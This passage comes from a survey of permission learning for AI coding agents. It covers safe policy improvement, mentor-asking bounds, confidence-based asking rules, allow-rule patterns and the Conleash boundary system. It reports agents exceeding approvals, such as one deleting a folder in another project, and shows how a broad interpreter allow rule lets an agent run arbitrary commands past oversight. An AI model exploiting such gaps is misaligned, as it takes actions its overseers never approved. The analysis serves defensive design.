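Unlike CQL, SPIBB doesn't drive the rare feature-branch pushes towards zero. It also lets the common actions move far from their old frequencies. If installing packages had the highest estimated value, the agent would install packages 98.9% of the time. A more detailed description of the state would prevent this, but fewer pairs would then reach a count of 20.

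### A budget instead of a cut-off

A hard threshold treats 19 visits and 21 visits very differently. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with an error budget ε for each state. The new policy must satisfy

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

where e(s, a) is an estimate of the error for that pair, which shrinks with the square root of its count. Moving probability to or from a rare action therefore uses more of the budget.

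For simplicity, suppose e is 1 divided by the square root of the count and the budget is 0.05. The coding agent could move 50 percentage points of probability from running tests to editing files, but only 15 from running tests to pushing to feature branches. It could not move any to deleting remote branches, because that action has a count of zero and therefore infinite error.

Nadjahi and colleagues reported that this method, Soft-SPIBB, was provably safe if the expected error of the next pair was less than 1/γ times the error of the current one, or 1.05 times for a discount factor γ of 0.95. Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption fails in very simple cases. For example, if an action leads to either of two end states with equal probability, each end state gets about half the visits, so its error is about 1.41 times that of the current pair. In randomly generated environments,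 they found no discount factor above 0.6 for which the assumption held.

They repaired the method by also requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline when judged by the returns in the data. On Wet Chicken with a million recorded steps, the repaired version guaranteed a score of at least 21.5, well below what the baseline already achieved. The guarantee held in all 10,000 runs. The worst 1% of its runs averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an error formula that accounts for how much the returns vary.

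### What the benchmarks found

The original experiments, now seven years old, are better evidence for SPIBB than its theorem is. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1%. On the grid, ordinary offline learning usually improved on the baseline but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large datasets. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them, and the learner relied on those examples. The lower-only variant stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. Standard SPIBB was slightly unsafe only with low thresholds and datasets of ten episodes.

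In randomly generated environments with 50 states, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs when the baseline was already close to the best policy. When the baseline was close to random, copying it made SPIBB too cautious on small datasets, and ordinary learning did better.

The lower-only variant has no safety guarantee, but it usually beat standard SPIBB, partly because the baseline tended to choose better-than-average actions, so good actions were already more common in the data. When a random policy collected the data instead, standard SPIBB was slightly better. Soft-SPIBB improved on both in Nadjahi and colleagues' tests. Scholl and colleagues later did better still with a version in which only increases in the probability of uncertain actions count towards the budget, though it also lacks a safety guarantee. They also found that methods that penalise uncertain values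 generally had the best average performance, while methods that restrict the policy did better in the worst runs.

### Larger problems

Counting works only if states repeat. For a simulated helicopter with continuous position and speed, Laroche and colleagues used *pseudo-counts*, which count each recorded use of the same action in a nearby state as a fraction of a case. Trained on 10,000 recorded steps, a standard deep Q-learning program did much worse than the baseline. SPIBB improved on the baseline's average at thresholds of 1 or more, and on its worst tenth of runs at thresholds of 8 or more. The theorem does not cover the neural-network version of SPIBB.

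More recently, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, proved similar guarantees for deep networks that learn a model of their environment. Their agent matched or outperformed strong methods on a standard set of Atari games. But it keeps acting while it learns, so the results don't help a learner that has only a fixed log.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) keeps the fixed dataset and adds a shield, which limits individual actions. Someone first lists the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions. The program then uses the data to calculate a range for each transition's probability. Assuming the worst values in those ranges, it blocks any action with too high a chance of reaching an unsafe state before a target state. It also removes these actions from the baseline policy.

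In the largest test of the shield, a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored better than the average unshielded run. The thresholds for copying the baseline were still chosen by hand, and ranged from 3 to 7. The shield's guarantee also depends on every state having at least one action that meets the limit. If a state has none, the practical version allows the action that comes closest and others nearly as good.

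### Asking as the fallback

None of these papers deals with approvals, so applying SPIBB to an approval record is an inference. The first difficulty is choosing the baseline. A baseline that copied the agent's proposals would push to the main branch 0.8% of the time, so the baseline has to include the developer's verdicts.

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) showed that SPIBB can use a baseline estimated from the data, which is useful when people supervised the data collection but nobody wrote down their policy. For the coding agent, the estimate would be the shares of executed actions in the table above. But an agent that copied those shares would push to feature branches 1.1% of the time without anyone checking the pushes, whereas the developer checked each of the original 12 and refused one. A faithful copy of the baseline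 has to include that check, so the agent must propose each push and wait for an answer.

Asking is therefore the natural fallback for a permission learner, and it has an advantage over copying a fixed policy because each answer adds to the record. Under SPIBB, the count for feature-branch pushes would stay at 11, while an agent that asks could reach 20 after nine more approvals. Some agents that ask a mentor have formal guarantees, though these depend on assumptions about how similar situations are.

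The lower-only variant also carries over well. A developer who wants to approve every push rarely minds if the agent pushes less often, although skipping a required test run would be a problem. Soft-SPIBB is a poor fit because its error budget lets the agent sometimes take uncertain actions, and even a small chance of an unauthorised action, such as deleting a colleague's branch, is a risk the developer hasn't approved.

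The count needs to change for approval records. SPIBB uses it to check whether the learner knows enough about an action, then uses rewards to determine whether the action is good. An approval record has no rewards, so the agent has to use the developer's verdicts instead. Package installs pass the threshold with 72 approvals, even though the developer refused one request in ten. If the agent counted both approvals and refusals with a threshold of 5, eight refusals would be enough for pushes to the main branch to pass. A workable rule would need a minimum number of approvals and a maximum refusal rate. After repeated refusals, the agent should probably stop proposing the action unless something relevant has changed.

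Permissions need far fewer examples than SPIBB's bound does, because the developer approves or refuses each request immediately and the learner doesn't have to predict long-term consequences. If the developer approves 20 requests out of 20, the true refusal rate is below 14% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 approvals in a row. Both figures assume that future requests resemble past ones and that the developer judged each request independently, an assumption that fails when reviewers are tired.

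Fatigue also breaks SPIBB's assumption that the fallback is acceptable. A turbine controller works just as well after 1,000 uses, but Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session. Raising SPIBB's threshold makes the learner more cautious, but for a permission learner it also produces more prompts, which may make each answer less reliable. Beyond some point, a higher threshold could make the agent less safe.

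### Safe on average

Even with accurate rewards and an attentive developer, safe policy improvement limits only the average loss. Suppose the baseline earns 1 point per task. A new policy earns 1.1 points on 999 of 1,000 tasks, but on the remaining one it deletes a colleague's branch and loses 50 points. Its average is about 1.05, so it counts as an improvement even with ζ = 0.

The same thing happens with approvals. Suppose the coding agent had stopped asking about each kind of action after 20 approvals, and the refusals were spread evenly through the record. It would have skipped about 917 of the 1,000 prompts. The developer would have approved 98.4% of the actions it took without asking, compared with 97.3% for the whole record. But about 15 actions the developer refused would have gone ahead, and the average doesn't show whether they were clumsy edits or malicious packages.

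Galesloot and colleagues' shield comes closer to what an overseer needs because it checks each action separately. A developer could list "a shared branch is missing" as an unsafe state, and the shield would block deletions that risked causing it, however much time they saved. But it can't detect an unauthorised action that does no damage. Conformal policy control offers another way to limit risk, by calibrating how far an agent may depart from a trusted policy.

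A count also depends on which cases the designer counts together. If the 290 approved edits covered 100 different files, the average would be about three per file, and the agent would have to keep asking about most of them. Pooling cases solves this, but the methods used by Laroche and colleagues and by Engelen and colleagues pool cases with similar results. Pushes to a feature branch and to the main branch use the same command and fail for many of the same technical reasons, so pooling them could improve an estimate of whether the next push will succeed. It would also hide the fact that people approved 11 of 12 pushes to the feature branch and refused all eight to the main branch.

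## Carrying an approval over to similar situations

An agent that ever acts alone has to treat some new situations like old ones. Research on agents that can ask a mentor for help gives the clearest theoretical answer to how different a new situation can be before an old approval stops being a good guide. The mentor in this research roughly corresponds to the overseer.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) start *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has to choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Since the agent has no evidence about which is which, no learning method can guarantee a good result.

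Researchers usually make assumptions that remove the problem. Some assume that the agent can recover from every mistake, perhaps because someone periodically resets it to the start. Others tell the agent in advance which actions are forbidden, or give it a policy they know to be safe. A less obvious approach is to judge the agent only on what it does after its mistakes. By that standard, an agent permanently trapped where every action is equally bad counts as a success. But resetting the agent doesn't restore a colleague's only copy of a branch, and nobody can list every forbidden action in advance.

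Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent starts with no knowledge and never observes its rewards, so it learns only from these answers. Its *regret* is the total reward the mentor would collect from the same starting point, minus the total the agent collects. As the number of steps grows, both the regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks should shrink to zero. Earlier regret bounds for agents with mentors assumed a finite number of situations and grew in proportion to that number, so they are useless for an agent that never sees the same situation twice.

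### Local generalisation

A mentor is useful only if the agent knows when to ask. Plaut and colleagues assume that what is right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones, which they call *local generalisation*:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Here s is the current situation, s′ is another one, and m(s) is the mentor's action in s. The probability of avoiding an irreparable error when taking action a in situation s is μ(s, a). Each situation is a list of n numbers, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between two of these lists, and the constant L limits how fast the probability can change with distance. If L = 0.5 and two situations are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other changes the probability of avoiding an irreparable error by at most 0.01.

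The formula compares two actions in the *same* situation. It requires only that the mentor's old answer be nearly as good as a fresh one, not that the two situations be equally dangerous.

An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), connects local generalisation to a more familiar assumption called Lipschitz continuity. Under this assumption, the safety of any given action changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the mentor always takes the safest action, Lipschitz continuity implies local generalisation with a constant of 2L.

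Neither paper is about permissions, so applying the assumption to an approval record is an inference. Let s describe a whole request, including the command and its circumstances, and suppose the agent can either go ahead or hold back. Let μ be the probability that the developer would not object. If the developer's verdicts are clear-cut, μ is 1 for an approved action and 0 for a refused one, so under the formula, every approved request must be at least 1/L away from every refused one. With L = 10, for example, an agent could safely extend each approval to any request less than 0.1 away, but no further without more information.

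### When the agent asks

The method combines a program that learns to predict the mentor's choices with a check on distance. At each step:

1. The program proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its stored situations for those in which the mentor chose that same action, and finds the nearest.
3. If the nearest is within a threshold ε, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor would do, and stores the situation with the answer.

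The agent also asks the mentor at random times, to train the program. If the situation is familiar, the agent carries out its own proposal even when the mentor's answer differs. This simplifies the proof, but a permission system should follow the mentor's answer.

Suppose a coding agent describes each request by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how hard the action is to undo and one for how much it affects other people's work. It has stored two verdicts, and ε = 0.05.

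| Request | Hard to undo | Affects others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to a feature branch | 0.20 | 0.20 | Approved earlier |
| Push to the main branch | 0.60 | 0.90 | Refused earlier |
| Push to a feature branch in another repository | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 from the approval: go ahead if the program proposes it |
| Delete a remote branch | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 from the approval, 0.36 from the refusal: ask |

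The agent asks about the deletion whichever option the program proposes, because neither stored verdict is close enough.

The search in step 2 doesn't check for refusals. If a refused request lay only 0.01 from the new push, the agent could still go ahead because of the approval 0.03 away. In theory, the local generalisation assumption makes this harmless, because both options would have to be almost equally good. An overseer who doubts that assumption could have the agent also ask whenever a refusal lies within ε.

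The safety guarantee comes from multiplying two limits. Training limits how many wrong actions the program proposes, and the distance check limits the harm from each to Lε. Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run then shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), while the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Regret grows at about the same rate as the number of questions. To show this, Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts: how much worse the agent's situations are than the mentor's, and how much worse its actions are within those situations. Irreversible mistakes matter in the first part. If copying an old answer barely changes what happens next, the agent's situations stay about as good as those the mentor would have reached.

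### What a detailed description costs

The number of dimensions n has a large effect. These are the results for 10,000 steps, ignoring constants:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Threshold ε | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 6,600 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 9,600 |

In one dimension, the agent uses a threshold of 0.01 and asks on a tenth of its steps. In ten dimensions, it uses a threshold of 0.43 and asks on two thirds of its steps, and each wrong action can do 43 times as much harm for the same L. With clear-cut verdicts, the smaller threshold is safe as long as L is below 100, but the larger one is safe only if L is below about 2.3.

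The agent has to ask more questions despite the looser threshold because high-dimensional spaces are so large. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, one stored answer covers up to 2% of the possible situations in one dimension but less than 0.1% in ten. Getting the agent to ask on only a tenth of its steps takes 10,000 steps in one dimension and 10²² in ten, which is far more requests than any developer will ever see.

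By the same calculation, the earlier algorithm from 2024 asked even more often, about 2,200 times in one dimension and 8,000 in ten. It also guaranteed that the agent would avoid catastrophe, but not that it would do anything useful.

These figures describe how the bounds scale and don't predict how often a real agent would ask. Most of a coding agent's requests are test runs and small edits, which probably cluster in a small part of the space. Plaut and colleagues also suggest that giving the agent an initial dataset could improve the bounds significantly, because the agent would not need to ask questions across the whole space. They leave the analysis to future work, but a record of 1,000 verdicts might serve as such a dataset.

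A designer can also reduce n by describing situations with fewer features, but this may merge cases the developer would treat differently. If the description omits whether a package install happens in a container or on the developer's laptop, the distance between an approved install and a refused one can be zero, in which case no value of L satisfies the assumption.

### What the mentor's answers must be like

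The guarantee also requires the agent to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure this simplicity in two ways. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of situations for which its policies can produce every possible combination of answers. A finite VC dimension is enough if situations arrive randomly enough that they can't concentrate too heavily on any small set. If an adversary can choose each situation, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that allows for sequences chosen to cause mistakes.

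For example, a developer might approve any purchase below a limit that the agent doesn't know. The class of such rules has a VC dimension of 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep picking amounts closer and closer to the limit.

The 2024 paper has a separate method for one-dimensional problems like this. The agent divides the range into short intervals, asks once in each interval and reuses the answer there. After it has used an interval many times, it splits the interval in half and asks again where needed. The method asks at most (D + 4) · g questions and adds at most 2LKT/g² to the risk. D is the width of the range, K is the number of stretches over which the answer stays the same, and the designer chooses g.

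A spending limit has K = 2, and D is 1 if amounts run from 0 to 1. With 10,000 purchases and g = 1,000, the agent asks at most 5,000 times and the added risk is at most 0.04L. With a million purchases and g = 10,000, the bound on added risk is the same, but the agent asks about at most 5% of purchases. The constants matter because, in the first example, a formula that scales as 1,000 questions allows up to 5,000.

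Local generalisation isn't enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into many short sections and choosing the correct action in each by coin toss. The agent then can't use an answer in one section to infer the correct action in its neighbours. Local generalisation still holds, because the wrong action is only slightly risky in the middle of a section and harmless at the edges.

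For example, suppose L = 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each mistake adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 80,000, even though the mentor is always safe. As T grows, catastrophe becomes nearly certain for any agent that asks questions on a share of steps that shrinks to zero. This holds even if the agent knows L and every future situation in advance.

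A simple policy isn't enough without local generalisation either. Suppose the mentor takes one action in one of 10,000 sections and the opposite action in all the others, and any wrong choice is fatal. An agent that can ask 1,000 questions has at least a 90% chance of never asking in that section, yet about 100 of a million random situations will fall there. A coding agent would face a similar problem if 10,000 branches looked safe to delete but one held the only copy of someone's work.

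These models also assume that the mentor gives the same answer whenever the same situation comes up. A developer whose verdicts vary breaks this assumption, unless the description of the situation includes whatever changed their mind. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as the mentor, and careless approvals lower that standard.

### Two commands one character apart

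The main objection is that the result depends on a distance that tracks risk, and the obvious distances between computer commands don't. In Git, `git push origin fix-1` uploads the branch fix-1 to the shared server. Adding a colon, as in `git push origin :fix-1`, deletes that branch from the server. If a text-based distance puts the two commands 0.01 apart, and the developer would approve the upload but refuse the deletion, L must be at least 100. At the ten-dimensional threshold of 0.43, approving the upload would also approve the deletion.

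Plaut and colleagues reply that a situation can be described in any way that works. In their example, two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm, probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump for any spot over 3 mm, a description that treated size as one smooth scale might violate local generalisation, but a better description would put the two spots far apart. They add that the agent doesn't need to know the description or L. It only needs to measure how far a new situation is from the nearest relevant one in its memory.

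This reply is correct, but most of the difficulty remains. A suitable description always exists if verdicts are consistent, because the description could include the verdict as a feature. However, the agent has to measure distance before it knows the verdict. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distances, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They say building such a detector is still a major open problem, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

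For a coding agent, it is probably sensible to measure the distance between two commands by their effects rather than their text. A program that parses the Git command can record that one version deletes something on a shared server and the other doesn't. This detects the difference the colon makes, but only because someone knew to look for deletions.

### Limited extrapolation in offline reinforcement learning

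Robots are an easier case than commands, because small changes to a robot's actions usually have small effects. If limited extrapolation didn't work for robots, there would be little reason to expect it to work for commands. Results from two offline reinforcement-learning methods suggest that it does work for robots, at least when the aim is a higher score.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let a learner consider actions within a distance ε_a of those in the data. Since even these nearby actions can have wrong values, the learning target gives them only part of the weight:

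target = r + γ · [λ · max over nearby actions of Q(s′, a′) + (1 − λ) · max over recorded actions of Q(s′, a′)]

If the Q-function changes by at most K per unit of distance, the resulting overestimate is at most λ · ε_a · K · γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, ε_a = 0.1 and K = 1, the bound is 9.9 for λ = 1 and about 2.5 for λ = 0.25. The practical version replaces the strict distance limit with a penalty, so the bound applies to it only loosely.

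On 15 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, the method scored a total of 1,183, compared with 1,033 for IQL, which learns values only from recorded actions. On six maze tasks, it scored 439 and IQL scored 392. Moderate extrapolation worked best. When Mao and colleagues raised λ too far, the learned values grew and in some runs diverged. They also note that if a network suits a task very well, unrestricted extrapolation could do better than their method.

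The new method's total score was 29% higher than IQL's on the three "medium" datasets, which came from partly trained agents, but only 2.5% higher on the three expert datasets. If a record of approved actions resembles expert data, extrapolating from it may do little to find better actions. The stronger reason to extrapolate would then be to ask people fewer questions.

An earlier study, *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2022), looked at where extrapolation goes wrong. In a simple task where an agent moves along a line, the neural network's value estimates were fairly accurate inside the region enclosed by the data and near its edges, but unreliable farther out. Li and colleagues therefore trained a function to estimate how far an action is from the data, and used it to limit the average distance of the policy's actions from the data.

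They tested this by deleting data from two small areas on the route through a maze. IQL, conservative Q-learning and another standard method got much worse, while the new method remained competitive because it could fill in the gaps. Its advantage was smaller on the intact benchmarks. Its maze total was 403 compared with 389 for IQL, which is well within the variation between runs. Setting the distance limit too tight hurt performance, while looser limits did fairly well.

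Filling gaps is more dangerous for permissions than for values. A developer may approve edits all over a project except to one file that contains passwords. That file can be surrounded by files the agent is allowed to edit, so an agent that interpolates would treat editing it as approved too.

Li and colleagues' distance function has a related weakness if applied to approvals. For a given state, it measures roughly the average distance to all the recorded actions, not the distance to the nearest one. Suppose half the recorded actions are at 0 on a line and half are at 1. The average distance is then 0.5 at every point between them, so an approved action at 0 gets the same score as an action at 0.5 that nobody has approved. Plaut and colleagues' nearest-neighbour check would tell them apart, since the distance to the nearest recorded action is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

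### Earlier rules for asking

By 2018, robotics researchers were already using familiarity to decide when a learner should act alone. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) extends DAgger, a method in which an expert labels the states a learner reaches. It trains several neural networks on the same task and lets the learner act only if the networks' proposed actions vary little (the doubt rule) and the average proposal is close to the expert's own action (the discrepancy rule).

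They also mapped the states in which each rule would let the learner act, which they called the *permitted set*, an idea close to that of an operating region. In a task where the learner balanced a pendulum, they adjusted both rules to permit the same number of states. The states permitted by the doubt rule clustered around familiar ones, while those permitted by the discrepancy rule were scattered, because the learner agreed with the expert by chance in some dangerous states.

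On a simulated running robot, the doubt rule also trained a better learner for the same loss of performance while the expert and learner shared control. This is encouraging for permission learning, because checking discrepancy requires the expert's choice and so can't reduce how often the overseer is asked. *CubeDAgger* (2025), for example, still uses the pair of thresholds for comparison.

Menda and colleagues recognised that their method treats familiar states as safe even when they are not. Some tasks have bottlenecks, where even an expert must often pass close to danger. A learner may know such a state well and still have little room for error. In the later theory, L would have to be large there, since a small difference in the situation could make the old action disastrous.

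*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) added a separate measure of risk to deal with bottlenecks. The robot asked for help if a state was novel, judged by disagreement among networks, or risky, judged by a low estimated chance of finishing the task. In simulation, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. After training, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts. Removing either measure reduced this to 49. When a person instead decided when to step in during training, the robot succeeded in 57.

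In a study with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots, the method produced an average of 9.2 completed tasks, compared with 5.1 for the next best methods. It also interrupted people less often. So a robot's requests for help can be better timed than a person's interventions, at least when the person is supervising several robots.

But Hoque and colleagues measure the risk of failing the task. A coding agent that deletes a colleague's branch to finish a clean-up would look low-risk by this standard, because the deletion completes the job. A permission system would have to estimate the chance that a person would refuse to allow the action, instead of the chance of success.

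Their way of setting the thresholds also has a drawback for permissions, because it limits interruptions but not unauthorised actions. The supervisor states how often the robot may ask, such as on 1% of steps, and the program sets each threshold so that about that share of past states would exceed it. Plaut and colleagues instead choose a distance that keeps the total harm small, and the number of questions follows from it. A limit on questions is much easier for the supervisor to manage. But the developer in the example refused 27 of 1,000 requests, and if the agent had been allowed only ten questions, at least 17 of those 27 actions would have gone ahead.

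## How permission-learning systems extend past approvals to new requests

Existing permission systems for AI agents extend approvals to new requests in one of two ways. Some store a rule that covers a group of requests and let the agent do anything the rule matches. Others train a model to predict what the person would answer. Both methods are simpler than measuring distances between requests, which these systems don't do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals for user-controlled permissions. It names two, IsolateGPT and GAAP, that turn a user's answers into rules for later requests, and one that predicts new answers from old ones.

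### Rules that match text

Claude Code users can stop permission prompts for a command by clicking "don't ask again" or by writing an *allow rule*, which contains a text pattern. For example, `Bash(ls:*)` covers every shell command that begins with `ls`, the command for listing files.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, such as `python:*` or `node:*`, but doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they refer to all users, almost everyone who had written a rule had one of these very broad ones. If they refer only to users with a rule, about 24% of all users had one.

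An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, so a rule that allows Python in effect allows any command. The agent can type `python -c` followed by a program of its own, and the rule will match whatever the program does. That program can do nearly anything the user's account can do. For example, it could start Git and delete a remote branch, even though the rule doesn't mention Git.

Suppose the developer's 600 approved test runs all used the command `python -m pytest`, and the developer, tired of the prompts, wrote the rule `python:*`. The approved support is still 600 runs of one command, but the operating region now includes almost everything the computer can do.

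Narrower patterns have the same weakness on a smaller scale. A rule that allows commands beginning with `git push origin` covers pushes to feature branches, but it also covers pushes to the main branch and `git push origin :branch-name`, which deletes a branch.

Anthropic's auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because they would let commands skip its classifier. Narrower rules still take effect before the classifier checks a command, and the broad ones apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

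Text patterns can also be too narrow. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) point out that a pattern for one harmless command doesn't cover other commands that carry the same risk, so the user has to approve each one separately. They describe a related problem with tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside services. A user who clicks "Always Allow" for a file search in a sales folder has also allowed the tool to search their whole home directory. Some agents let the user restrict the rule to one project, but this only controls when the rule is active and doesn't limit where the tool can search.

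### Conleash: limits on what a call does

Li and colleagues built a system called Conleash that stores what a request does instead of how someone would type it. A language model translates each tool call into a *boundary* with four parts:

- where the input comes from, such as one file, its folder, the whole computer or the internet
- where the output goes
- whether the data are sensitive
- which effects the call has, out of read, write, delete, execute and start another program

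With six kinds of location, two levels of sensitivity and five effects in any combination, there are 2,232 possible boundaries, before counting the file patterns that can narrow them further. A new call goes ahead if every part of its boundary fits inside the same approved rule:

call ⊑ rule ⟺ input ⊑ input′ and output ⊑ output′ and sensitivity ⊑ sensitivity′ and effects ⊑ effects′

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than", and the primes mark the parts of the rule. Suppose the developer has approved reading non-sensitive files in the folder `/project/src` into the agent's working memory. The next requests would go like this:

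| Request | Outside the rule because | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read another ordinary file in `src` | Nothing | Go ahead |
| Edit a file in `src` | It writes | Ask |
| Read a file in `/project/secrets` | The folder is different and the data are sensitive | Ask |
| Upload a file from `src` to a website | The output goes to the internet | Ask |

Conleash's permission prompts offer several scopes, such as this file, this folder or everything under `src`, so the user decides how far each approval extends. This is safer than the automatic method that Li and colleagues describe as the theoretical ideal, which looks for the smallest set of rules that reproduces all past decisions. If a user had never refused anything, a handful of rules that allowed everything would reproduce their decisions.

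Conleash stores refusals as well as approvals. If several rules cover a call, it follows the most specific ones, and if those conflict, it asks the user. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm lacks this check for refusals. Conleash users can also write fixed prohibitions that override every approval, such as never sending files from a certain folder to outsiders. Conleash enforces these by tracking sensitive data from step to step, so compressing a sensitive file before emailing it doesn't get around the prohibition.

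Li and colleagues tested Conleash on 984 sequences of tool calls, with 3,538 steps. It made the right decision on 98.2% of the steps, let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that went too far. However, a language model wrote the sequences, and Li and colleagues worked out the right answers by simulating the consent process, so the test mostly measures how consistently the translating model labels similar calls. Conleash got every step right in only 82.6% of the sequences that involved several tool servers. Some of the errors were unnecessary prompts, because the model had labelled a later call more strictly than an earlier one to the same tool. Labelling a call too mildly would be more serious, because the call could then match a rule that shouldn't cover it.

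They also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. In 291 of the 1,435 tool calls, the agent went beyond what the developer had already approved. In one case, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. Conleash caught 278 of these calls (95.5%), auto mode caught six, and a permanent "Always Allow" for each tool caught none. The comparison with auto mode favours Conleash because Li and colleagues labelled the calls using Conleash's own definition of a boundary, whereas auto mode checks for dangerous actions. They acknowledge that the two systems solve different problems. The 291 calls were about a fifth of the total, and the developers might have been happy with many of them. The replay shows that Conleash detects when an agent exceeds an approval, but not how often it would have been worth asking the developer.

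In a study with 16 people, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with ordinary tool-level prompts. Li and colleagues consider this a safety gain because each of Conleash's permissions had a limited scope. But 13 of the 16 had said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. People with that habit may well pick the widest option available for the same reason.

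A boundary also leaves out details that matter to people, such as how long an approval lasts and which task it is for. Conleash can't express "allow this for today", and an approval to read customer files for one job would still apply during the next. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user has asked it to do, but a boundary's four labels describe only what the agent may do.

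### Broader categories and rule mining

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* goes further than Conleash by grouping actions from all tools according to their consequences. Users chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. One rule about deletion then covers emails, files and calendar entries.

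The system built for these rules uses a language model to label each tool from its name, description and input format. If no rule applies or the model has low confidence, the system asks the user. In a simulation of "never" rules, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that the labels failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category. Asking about low-confidence labels reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. The labels also describe a tool's general abilities and ignore the details of a particular call, so a tool that runs Git commands would get the same label whether it was uploading a branch or deleting one.

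People were also reluctant to commit themselves in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. A system can avoid this by writing broader rules itself. Janus, a framework that the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab used to evaluate six designs for permission assistants, includes an assistant that does this from a single decision. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

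Companies had to choose how broad to make their access rules long before AI agents existed. In *access-rule mining*, a program reads a log of which employees used which files or services and looks for a short set of rules that would produce the same log. Because the log contains only a small share of all possible requests, a broad rule rarely contradicts it. For example, a rule that allowed everything would agree with 97.3% of the verdicts in the coding agent's record. It would do badly only on a subset such as pushes to the main branch, where it would be wrong in all eight cases.

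One measure of over-permissiveness compares the rights a rule grants with the rights people have used. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Ajar* that researchers have used this comparison for Android apps and cloud accounts. It would flag the developer's `python:*` rule, because the rule grants the right to run any program and the developer has used it for only one. But a large gap between granted and used rights isn't always a problem. The developer has approved edits to only some of the project's files and may be happy for the agent to edit most of the others.

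### Predicting what a person would answer

Some systems predict what a person would decide instead of applying rules, and much of the early work on them concerned phones. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera and colleagues studied 131 Android users and trained a classifier on their decisions about app permissions. It predicted 96.8% of the decisions correctly and made about a quarter as many errors as asking users only the first time an app requested a permission. It also took account of changes in context, such as whether the user was actively using the app.

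But phones have a short, fixed list of permissions. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier predictors for phones and voice assistants could handle only known types of data, and that some notable ones covered just 15. An agent regularly encounters new types, so Wu and colleagues used a language model, which can make a prediction about any request that someone can describe.

In the study, 205 participants trained an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with tools such as a banking or travel-booking service. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". For each decision, the predictor records the user's original question, the type of data, the tool requesting it and the answer. It also has the person's age group, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy.

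The collaborative-filtering model first estimates the person's answer to the new request. OpenAI's o3-mini then predicts whether the person would grant or refuse permission, using their past decisions and any high-confidence estimates from the first model.

To test the predictor, Wu and colleagues used 7,563 decisions from 181 people. They hid a fifth of the questions at a time and predicted the answers from the rest. The rates they report correspond to roughly these counts:

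| | Predicted grant | Predicted refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
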